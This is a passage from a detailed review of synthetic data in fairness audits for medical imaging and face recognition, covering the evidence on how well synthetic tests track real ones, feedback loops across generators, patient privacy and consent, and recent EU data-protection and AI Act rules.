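van Breugel and Seedat's method trains a generator on the real test set, so that it can apply patterns from the whole set to a small group. On tables, its estimates for small groups were closer to the truth than those from the few real records. van Breugel and colleagues also train several generators independently and use the spread of their results as a measure of uncertainty. That spread does not reveal a mistake that all the generators share, such as drawing eczema too red.

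This method helps a data holder with few records, but an outsider has no real test set to train the generators on. The holder could instead publish several synthetic datasets, each from a separately trained generator, so that outsiders could see where the datasets differ. Publishing several datasets may also help with training. In *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), classifiers trained on one synthetic dataset did particularly badly on small groups, but classifiers trained on datasets from several generators did better on those groups than classifiers trained on the real data.

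### Chest X-rays

In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a disease classifier on both real and synthetic chest X-rays. They trained the classifier on the MIMIC archive, where 72% of the patients are white and 4% are Asian. They made the synthetic X-rays from real radiologists' reports and patient details, using ChexGen, a generator they had trained on about 960,000 chest X-rays paired with descriptions.

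The classifier's scores on the two test sets correlated at 0.995 by sex, 0.930 by age, and 0.831 for combinations of sex, race and age. On both sets, the classifier did worse for women and for patients aged 66 and over. Ji and colleagues give no correlation for race alone.

Synthetic and real scores can be highly correlated without being equal. If every synthetic score were half the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The 0.995 must cover several scores for each sex, because one score per sex would give only two points, and any two points have a correlation of 1 or −1. If those scores were for different diseases, the correlation could be high mainly because some diseases are easier to detect than others in both kinds of image. The gap between the sexes was only 2.5 points, so a synthetic test could get the direction of the gap wrong and still have a correlation near 1.

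Ji and colleagues then generated extra training images for the scarce groups. The F1 score of the worst-served racial group rose from 0.32 to 0.39, and the gap between racial groups shrank from 2.9 points to 1.2. The worst-served group gained far more than the gap narrowed, so the gap did not shrink because results got worse for the better-served groups.

### COVID-19 scans

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chest CT scans labelled by sex, age band and COVID-19 status. They used this one generator for both training and testing a classifier, which predicted whether each slice (cross-section) of a scan came from a patient with COVID-19. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The groups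 are the ten combinations of sex and age band.

| Training data | Average MCC | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The last two rows use almost the same images, and both classifiers started from ImageNet weights, so comparing them is a better test of training order than the RoentGen-v2 experiment on X-rays. However, the classifier in the last row also had an extra round of training. The balance of patients in the synthetic slices also mattered. When they had the same uneven mix of patients as the real slices, pretraining on them gave worse results than using the real data alone.

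The generator was trained on 62,829 other slices, so this result doesn't show that 585 real slices are enough. The test slices also seem to come from those 62,829. If so, the synthetic images could have passed information about the test patients to the classifier, which would exaggerate the benefit.

For the audit, Ibrahim and colleagues took a classifier trained on real slices, in five versions with different random starts, and measured its performance by group on three test sets:

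- a large real set of 71,037 slices from 746 patients, which served as the truth
- a small real set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients, like one a hospital might have
- synthetic sets of 71,037 slices with the same mix of patients as the large real set

Seven of the ten groups could be compared. The synthetic test ranked them in the same order as the large real set, both by MCC and by the share of COVID-19 slices detected. The small real set's rankings had correlations of only 0.61 and 0.68 with those of the large set. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic estimate of MCC was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. In larger groups, the synthetic estimate was less accurate, with an average error of 0.178 compared with 0.070 for the small real set.

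However, the comparison gives the synthetic test an advantage. The 62,829 slices used to train the generator make up about 72% of the pool the team drew the two real test sets from. The generator had therefore learned from most of the patients used to establish the correct result, while the small real set consisted of different patients. A hospital in the position the study describes would have only the small set to learn from.

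There are other reasons for caution. A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33–37% of the synthetic slices, compared with 20% for guessing, so either that classifier was weak or the images showed age poorly. The synthetic estimates were also less accurate for large groups than for small ones, although the generator had more examples of the large groups. With seven groups, one or two unusual results could explain this. The threshold of 1,500 slices corresponds to only about 17 patients.

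### Faces in criminal investigations

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026), Geradts checked a synthetic audit against several collections of real faces. Forensic laboratories can report a face comparison as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the observed similarity is 1,000 times as likely if the two pictures show the same person as if they show different people. If a laboratory converts similarity scores into ratios the same way for everyone, the ratios will be too high for groups whose members the software tends to confuse.

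Geradts generated images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, made versions that imitated security-camera footage, and tested eight face-recognition systems. South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches on the imitation footage, while European faces had almost none. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs.

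In tests on real faces, the effect was mostly in the same direction. In two collections with known identities, the ratios were too high for Indian faces and too low for white ones. For Asian faces, they were too high in one collection and slightly too low in the other. The size of the effect varied much more than its direction. The table shows how many times more strongly the ratios supported a match for the most overstated group than for the most understated one, as a range across the systems tested.

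| Test faces | Difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, main generator | 5 to 9 times |
| Synthetic, second generator | 2 to 3 times |
| Real, Balanced Faces in the Wild | 6 to 15 times |
| Real, Racial Faces in-the-Wild | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

The real collections have four broad groups instead of 18, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the synthetic ones. But the two synthetic rows use the same written descriptions of people, and changing the generator cut the difference by more than half. One reason is that generators make faces in some groups too alike, which produces more false matches whatever software compares them. With one generator, Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates and 26% of the Northern European ones.

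Geradts therefore recommends using synthetic faces to find a bias and test remedies, but not to state how large the bias is, and advises using a second generator and at least one set of real faces. A company that certified its software as fair using only synthetic faces would be ignoring this advice. The same risk applies to the facial-recognition audit discussed in *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024).

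### What real data an audit still needs

A synthetic test is most useful as a warning that a group with a large gap needs a closer look with real images. A small gap is weak evidence of fairness, because a generator that blurs the differences between groups also produces one. The ranking of groups is more reliable than the size of a gap, at least for X-rays, CT scans and faces. None of these studies tested skin photographs, where the main worry is that the generator depicts dark skin incorrectly.

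Before relying on a synthetic test, researchers need to compare its results with results on real images from each group of interest. Those images need reliable diagnoses and must not have been used to train the generator. If a classifier's accuracy is about 80%, checking the synthetic estimate to within 10 points takes about 62 real images per group, and checking it to within 5 points takes about 246. Each image has to come from a different patient. DDI's 207 images of dark skin would nearly be enough for the stricter check if the generator had not been trained on them. The check should also include a classifier known to do badly on one group, to see whether the synthetic test also gives a low accuracy estimate for that group.

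The hospital can run the recipient's classifier on its private photographs and send back the number of correct answers for each group, so the recipient doesn't need to hold the images. The hospital can also add a formal privacy guarantee with little loss of precision. With one photograph per patient, Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 correct answers, or 0.7 percentage points in a group of 207. The uncertainty from having only 207 patients is about four times as large. Each further test uses more of the privacy budget, so the hospital would have to limit how many it runs.

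### Training on the output of earlier models

Synthetic data can also be used to train another generator. A recipient might train one on a hospital's synthetic images and publish the results, or a developer might collect generated images from the web without knowing they are synthetic. Each new generator then learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were real features of patients.

Small groups can disappear from the data even if every generator is unbiased. Suppose 2% of the original images show very dark skin and someone trains the next generator on 100 images. The chance that none of the 100 shows very dark skin is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, no later generator in the chain can bring the group back without outside data. Real generators also tend to overproduce common kinds of image, which speeds up the loss.

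Labels can drift in a similar way. Suppose 70% of the people with a certain job are women, and a model predicts people's sex from their job alone. If it predicts "woman" 70% of the time, its labels keep the original proportion, but if it always picks the more likely answer, it labels everyone with that job a woman, and the next model learns from those labels. *Data Feedback Loops* reports more generally that how much the bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

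Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated both processes on several datasets, including CelebA and FairFace. They started with a generator trained on the original data and two labelling models, one for the task and one for the person's group. They then built three kinds of chain:

- **Classifiers only.** The original generator supplies all the synthetic images, but each classifier learns from labels that the previous classifier assigned.
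- **Generators only.** Each generator learns from the previous one's images. A new classifier trains on each generation, with labels from the original labelling model.
- **Both.** Each generator learns from the previous generator, and each classifier takes its labels from the previous classifier.

The training data could also include real data that changes as people react to the models. If a classifier often gives a negative label to one group, the next real sample contains more negative examples from that group. This imitates people leaving a service that works badly for them.

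The chains of generators drifted towards the majority, and performance and fairness could get worse within a few generations, even when the original data was unbiased. On CelebA, combining both chains reduced accuracy by 15% and caused the minority group to disappear completely.

As a correction, Wyllie and colleagues propose STAR, which fills each training batch according to quotas for every combination of group and label. It draws on algorithmic reparation, the idea that developers should use models to make up for past discrimination instead of treating the recorded data as neutral. In the simulations, STAR reduced the differences between groups. However, it requires knowing each image's group and having a generator that still produces usable images of that group, because quotas cannot restore a rash that earlier generators have stopped drawing correctly.

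In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin looked at which problem appears first in language models. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In one version the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it generated new ones from prompts with three real examples.

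The fairness score is based on how much more often the model recognises a profession correctly for one sex than for the other, and a higher score means the model is less fair. The quality measure is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Gap, real openings | MMLU, real openings | Gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
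| 0 (real text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

With real openings, the gap grew in the first round while MMLU barely changed, so anyone tracking only MMLU would have had no warning until the second round, when it dropped. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, improved throughout. But Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become more predictable.

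In the version with three examples, the gap had nearly returned to its starting value by round 5. But by then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the model had recovered. The gap also rose and fell by several points between rounds, so any single change is uncertain. Still, it was above its starting value in all 20 synthetic rounds, including ten in which each new model started afresh instead of continuing from the last. MMLU scores fell more slowly in those ten rounds.

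When a hospital publishes synthetic images once, there is one generator and one round of classifiers, and the hospital still has the original photographs. Neither study closely resembles that situation. Wyllie and colleagues' chains are closer to what happens when outsiders build new generators from published images, or use an old classifier to label new images. The language-model rounds in which each model starts afresh resemble a series of developers who each train on the previous one's output, but they tested one small model and looked at gender and jobs in text. Proskurina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which keeping enough human-made data in the training set prevented or slowed the general loss of quality. A hospital that wants to update its synthetic images should therefore go back to its photographs, and it should label the published images as synthetic so that others don't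 mistake them for photographs of patients.

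## Privacy, consent and law when synthetic data is shared

Suppose a hospital has photographs of ten patients who have both very dark skin and a rare skin disease. A generator can help similar patients elsewhere only if it learns how the disease looked on those ten, but one of its images might then resemble a patient closely enough for a relative to recognise them. The general argument has three premises:

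1. A classifier serves a rare group well only if its training data contains information about that group.
2. That information comes from few people.
3. The fewer people a model learns from, the more it can reveal about each of them.

If all three are true, better accuracy for a rare group costs its members more privacy than other patients give up.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is partly false. Under Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, part of a group's error shrinks as images from any group are added. A model pretrained on public images also needs fewer images from the hospital's patients. But public images seem to contain little information about skin disease, so the premise mostly holds for rare skin diseases. Pretraining on public images also shifts some of the privacy risk to other people. Most people pictured in a web collection never agreed to have their pictures used to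 train a generator, which can memorise those pictures too.

The second premise is often true of the archive but not of the population. Gröger and colleagues found dark skin far scarcer in public dermatology images than among people who visit dermatologists. For a common disease, recruiting more patients with dark skin therefore gives the classifier more information and makes it depend less on any one person. Recruitment can't do this for a disease that is rare everywhere. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a study of 20,000 people with dark skin would include about two cases.

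The third premise can be made exact for a simple statistic. Suppose the hospital publishes the share of a group's n patients who have some sign of disease, with Laplace noise for differential privacy. The noise in the share has a standard deviation of √2/(nε). Keeping that to 5 percentage points requires

ε = √2 / (0.05 × n)

ε is about 0.006 for 5,000 patients and about 0.57 for 50, so the smaller group's privacy guarantee is about 100 times weaker. The hospital can give the two groups equal protection or equal precision, but not both.

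A generator can learn some things without exposing anyone. If it is trained on 5,000 patients, it can learn that a rash looks purple on dark skin without depending on any one of them, because the pattern is shared. If it is trained on only two, it cannot separate the usual shape of the rash from its shape on one person's arm. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contains many rare kinds of example, a learner may have to memorise individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy. The conflict between privacy and accuracy is therefore strongest for diseases that are rare everywhere, and much weaker for groups that are merely missing from existing archives.

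### Do rare records leak more?

In 2022, Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso tested privacy attacks on synthetic versions of personal records. They found that ordinary generators could leave unusual records exposed, and that generators with differential privacy protected them better but produced less useful data. They also found it hard to predict which patterns a generator would keep, so a data holder could not know in advance whom the synthetic data would expose.

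Bogdan Kulynych, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues studied the same inequality in classifiers that year. Membership inference succeeded more often against some subgroups than others in realistic settings, and differential privacy limited the difference. They also warned that naive measurements can exaggerate it. A test of leakage by skin tone would therefore need many images. To estimate the attack's false positive rate for people with dark skin, a researcher needs photographs of dark skin that were not used to train the generator. With only 48 of them, a single false positive is a rate of 2%, so the usual 1% threshold would be meaningless.

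Generators can also reproduce patients' images. In 2025, Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues examined latent diffusion models trained on several collections of medical scans. Their copy detector classed about 37% of the patient data as memorised and about 69% of the synthetic samples as copies. Larger training sets and smaller models reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. These averages do not show whether unusual patients' images were copied more often, but a generator fine-tuned on one rare disease has a small training set, which makes copying more likely.

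Evidence on whether synthetic faces reveal real people is mixed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that other researchers found real identities leaking into DCFace, a synthetic collection. The evidence for HyperFace was inconclusive, but the resemblance to real people was strongest in images of children. Children may be scarce in the training photographs, which would fit the third premise. Some of the resemblance may also be an artefact of the measurement, because face-matching software confuses children with one another more often than it does adults.

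For skin photographs, the question remains open, since Chung and colleagues did not report their attack results by skin type.

### Diversity that exists only in the counts

Whitney and Norman call synthetic data "diversity-washing" when it only superficially addresses complaints that a dataset is unrepresentative. Their example is an evaluation of facial recognition that one of them worked on. Companies often measure accuracy on good photographs, whereas police may search with a blurred frame from a security camera. The evaluators took photographs of celebrities from CASIA-WebFace, put each in a digital line-up of similar faces, and then degraded it step by step to see how often the software still chose the right person.

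The team also wanted kinds of faces that the photographs lacked, so it used commercial software from Synthesis AI. In the first test, the team requested a random mixture of races. The resulting set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were white. The software had too few variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

A second example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 computer-generated faces derived from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women and several other groups. If the generated faces kept the proportions of the scans, about 5,900 would show Black men, all derived from those 30 heads with different hair, expressions and clothes. Whitney and Norman add that little is known about how the designers chose those features, or how closely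 the distribution of the features matches real populations.

Some skin datasets have the same weakness, including cgDDI and the images Rezk and colleagues made from three photographs of darker skin. A dataset's documentation should therefore state how many images each group has and how many real people they are based on.

One reply is that images from a narrow source can still be useful. Synthetic faces and X-rays raised accuracy on real test images for several badly served groups, and that gain isn't superficial. The objection is much stronger when synthetic images are used for testing, because the evaluation then also excludes anyone the generator leaves out. Whitney and Norman don't reject synthetic data altogether. They think their own evaluation needed it, because its purpose was to check unfounded claims about software used in criminal justice and collecting new faces would have caused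 harms of its own.

### Consent of the people behind the generator

Their second objection is that synthetic data can bypass consent. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive people about how they collect and use data, and it does not have to prove intent. In several settlements, including those with the photo app Everalbum and WeightWatchers' Kurbo app, the FTC made the company delete both the data and the models trained on it, and losing a model can cost a company far more than a fine.

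Enforcing such an order requires knowing which models were derived from which people's data. If one company trains a generator on photographs it should not hold, and another trains a classifier on the generator's output, the only record connecting the classifier to those photographs may be the first company's, if it kept one.

Whitney and Norman use the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to show what could be lost. Its facial recognition system falsely marked people from certain groups as likely criminals, which the FTC treated as an unfair practice. The system had also learned from shop camera footage of people who had not consented, so the FTC might have stopped it earlier, when the data was collected. If Rite Aid had trained the system on synthetic faces, the FTC could have claimed only unfairness, and it would have had to wait until the system was in use. Because these cases ended in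 settlements, courts have not decided how far the FTC's powers reach.

The opposing case rests on how developers obtained real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues listed 16 large collections, many scraped from the web without explicit consent, and found that ten were no longer available from their creators, although copies often still circulate. They regard synthetic faces as an ethical necessity, but accept that the label "synthetic" is not enough and recommend that generators use either no real faces or only those of people who agreed.

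DigiFace-1M comes close to that standard, because it uses only 511 scans, all of people who had consented. But a model trained on it averages 83.5% on five standard face-matching tests, compared with 94.7% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace. Digi2Real makes the same faces look more realistic using Arc2Face, a generator trained on the web collection WebFace42M, and raises the average to 88.1%. So part of the improvement comes from images of millions of people outside the group that consented.

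Consent from a few individuals also doesn't cover the other people the resulting system affects. Data from a few volunteers with dark skin can make it possible to classify everyone who resembles them, including people who would have refused. Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, which would give them some control over how the data represents them and what it is used for. But this would not increase the number of patients with a rare disease, and someone would still have to decide who speaks for the community.

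### Europe's rule on sensitive data and bias

European privacy law gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including health data and data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. A photograph of a patient's rash is protected in this way. Developers may need such data to find out whether a classifier works poorly for one group, so Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use it, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

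The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rule still allows a provider to use sensitive data only if the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider must also record why other data would not work.

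The new article covers more people than the old one. Providers of any AI system or model may now rely on it, as may organisations that use such systems, but this extension does not require them to look for bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised against loosening it. The final law keeps the word "strictly", which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) attributes to the Parliament and Council.

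How often real data passes this test depends on evidence like that in the previous section. In one audit there, a large gap on real records almost vanished on synthetic ones, which is a good reason to conclude that synthetic data could not reveal the bias. Synthetic data may be enough for correcting a bias, since balanced synthetic faces did much of the correcting in AIM-Fair. But a developer usually has to compare synthetic results with real ones to find out that the synthetic data is inadequate. The sensible reading is that developers should use a small real sample first, and more only if the synthetic results don't match. The article does not say this explicitly, and regulators have yet to show how they will apply the article.

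Two other conditions affect audits. First, other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data. Yuan and Wang's scheme, in which an outside auditor takes the real records and makes a private copy, would therefore need a different legal basis. Having the hospital run a classifier on its own photographs and return only the number of correct answers would fit this condition much better. Second, the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Deletion protects patients but makes it harder to test the next version of the classifier on the same people.

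### What medical-device rules add

A classifier that diagnoses skin cancer will usually count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also require the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law, including medical device law, already protects people as well as the Act does, so that developers need not meet the same requirement twice.

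The American, Canadian and British device regulators issued ten joint principles for machine learning in 2021. The principles do not mention synthetic data, but two of them apply to it. Under one, training and test data should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex and race. Under the other, developers should address every source of dependence between the training and test sets. A generator trained on the test patients' photographs is such a source, even if the classifier itself was not trained on them. Several studies in earlier sections may have had this problem.

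### When synthetic images are personal data

If a synthetic image counts as personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for publishing it, and patients keep rights over it that are hard to honour once strangers have downloaded copies. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, treats data as anonymous, and therefore not personal, if it does not relate to a person or if the chance of identifying that person is insignificant in practice.

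Van Breugel and van der Schaar argue that synthetic records cannot be linked to named people, the usual danger with anonymised tables, because a generator makes each record from scratch. Their argument does not hold if the generator copies a photograph, or if the images contain patients' real lesions, as many in cgDDI do. The EDPB treats inference as a separate danger. Synthetic data fails its test for inference if someone can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own record and could affect their rights or interests.

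The guidelines suggest checking whether an inference about a person depends on their record by generating the synthetic data twice, once with the record and once without. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the synthetic data, so a small ε is strong evidence that a dataset would pass this check.

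A dataset is anonymous only if every person in it is sufficiently protected, so low average leakage is not enough. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. If ten of 10,000 synthetic images are recognisable copies of patients' images, a hospital has to treat all 10,000 as personal data unless it separates the ten from the rest.

The attacker must also have good reason to believe the answer. The EDPB considers it insufficient, for example, if an attack correctly infers one employee's salary but the attacker cannot tell which guess is correct. Confidence also depends on who is tested. If an attack identifies 8% of the patients in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of other people, close to what Chung and colleagues found for one generator, then 89% of the people it flags were in the data when half of those tested were. When only one in 1,000 of those tested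 was in the data, the figure falls below 1%. The same images could therefore be risky if the attacker is a colleague who knows that someone visited the clinic, but nearly harmless if the attacker is a stranger testing random photographs.

Whether data is anonymous therefore depends partly on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court accepted that the same information can be personal for its sender and anonymous for its recipient. The Maltese regulator's notice, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (IDPC, 2026), dates the ruling to 4 September 2025. The data may be anonymous for an institute with good security and no other information about the patients. A public website is different because its visitors can include relatives, journalists and criminals. A contract that forbids identification helps, but under the guidelines it cannot replace technical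 protection.

The court also held that the sender must tell people who their data will go to, even if the recipient cannot identify them. It is less clear how this applies to synthetic images made from the data. But making these images uses the real photographs and needs its own legal basis. A hospital that plans to train a generator should therefore tell patients about it, and should not call the images anonymous unless they are.

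These rules may change. The public consultation on the draft guidelines ended on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). EU institutions were also negotiating the legal definition of personal data at the time of the draft, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB draft guidelines on anonymization and AI web scraping spotlight re-identification risks* (2026).

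### Alternatives to publishing synthetic images

A hospital has other ways to let outsiders benefit from its photographs, and they distribute the gains and risks differently.

| Arrangement | Who gains most | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public synthetic images without a formal guarantee | Developers, who need no approval | Patients the generator copied, and later patients if the images show disease wrongly |
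| Public photographs from volunteers | Developers, and groups missing from older archives | The volunteers |
| Controlled access to real photographs | Approved researchers, and groups whose rare signs a generator might lose | Patients, if the system leaks |
| Federated training | The hospitals that take part | Patients, if model updates leak, and groups treated mainly at small hospitals |
| A classifier trained on real photographs with differential privacy | Patients who want strong protection | Small groups, through lower accuracy |

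Collecting images with consent, as SCIN did, directly addresses the scarcity of real images. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony released in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony paid the participants, who described their own age and ancestry and can withdraw their consent later. FHIBE is for testing fairness, not for training, and has no diagnoses. If a participant withdraws, removing their picture from the official copy does not erase it from copies already downloaded. Volunteers also accept a risk of being recognised, which is greater for someone with a rare disease than for someone with acne.

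Under controlled access, researchers work on the real photographs inside a secure system, and the hospital checks what they take out. The classifier can learn signs that a generator would have blurred, and fewer people can misuse the images. However, getting access takes longer, and the hospital decides who gets in, which may favour established teams over small ones. A hospital can also put synthetic images behind the same controls, which makes them more likely to count as anonymous for the people allowed to use them.

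Federated training leaves the photographs where they are. Each hospital trains a copy of the model and sends its weights to a central server, which in the standard method averages them in proportion to the number of images:

combined weights = Σ (n_c / n) × weights from hospital c

Here n_c is the number of images at hospital c and n is the total. A clinic with 200 images in a network with 10,000 images gets 2% of the influence, even if it treats most of the network's patients with dark skin. The server can correct this if hospitals report how the model performs for each group, but Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2024) point out in *Using Synthetic Data to Mitigate Unfairness and Preserve Privacy* that such reports can leak information too. If a clinic has three patients with dark skin and psoriasis, a reported accuracy of 67% means the model got exactly one wrong.

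One proposal is for each hospital to send synthetic data only once. The hospital first creates a synthetic dataset designed so that a model trained on it treats groups equally on the hospital's real records. It then trains a differentially private generator on that dataset and sends only the generator's output. The method is for tabular data. Its noise hides any one record of the first synthetic dataset, but a real patient can influence many of those records at once, so the protection for patients may be much weaker than one would expect from the stated ε.

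Training the classifier itself with differential privacy avoids that problem, because the privacy limit, ε, applies directly to each patient's photograph. But the added noise tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups, whose members may also be harmed most by a leak. A hospital that sets one ε for everyone should therefore ask those patients whether they would rather risk lower accuracy or a leak.
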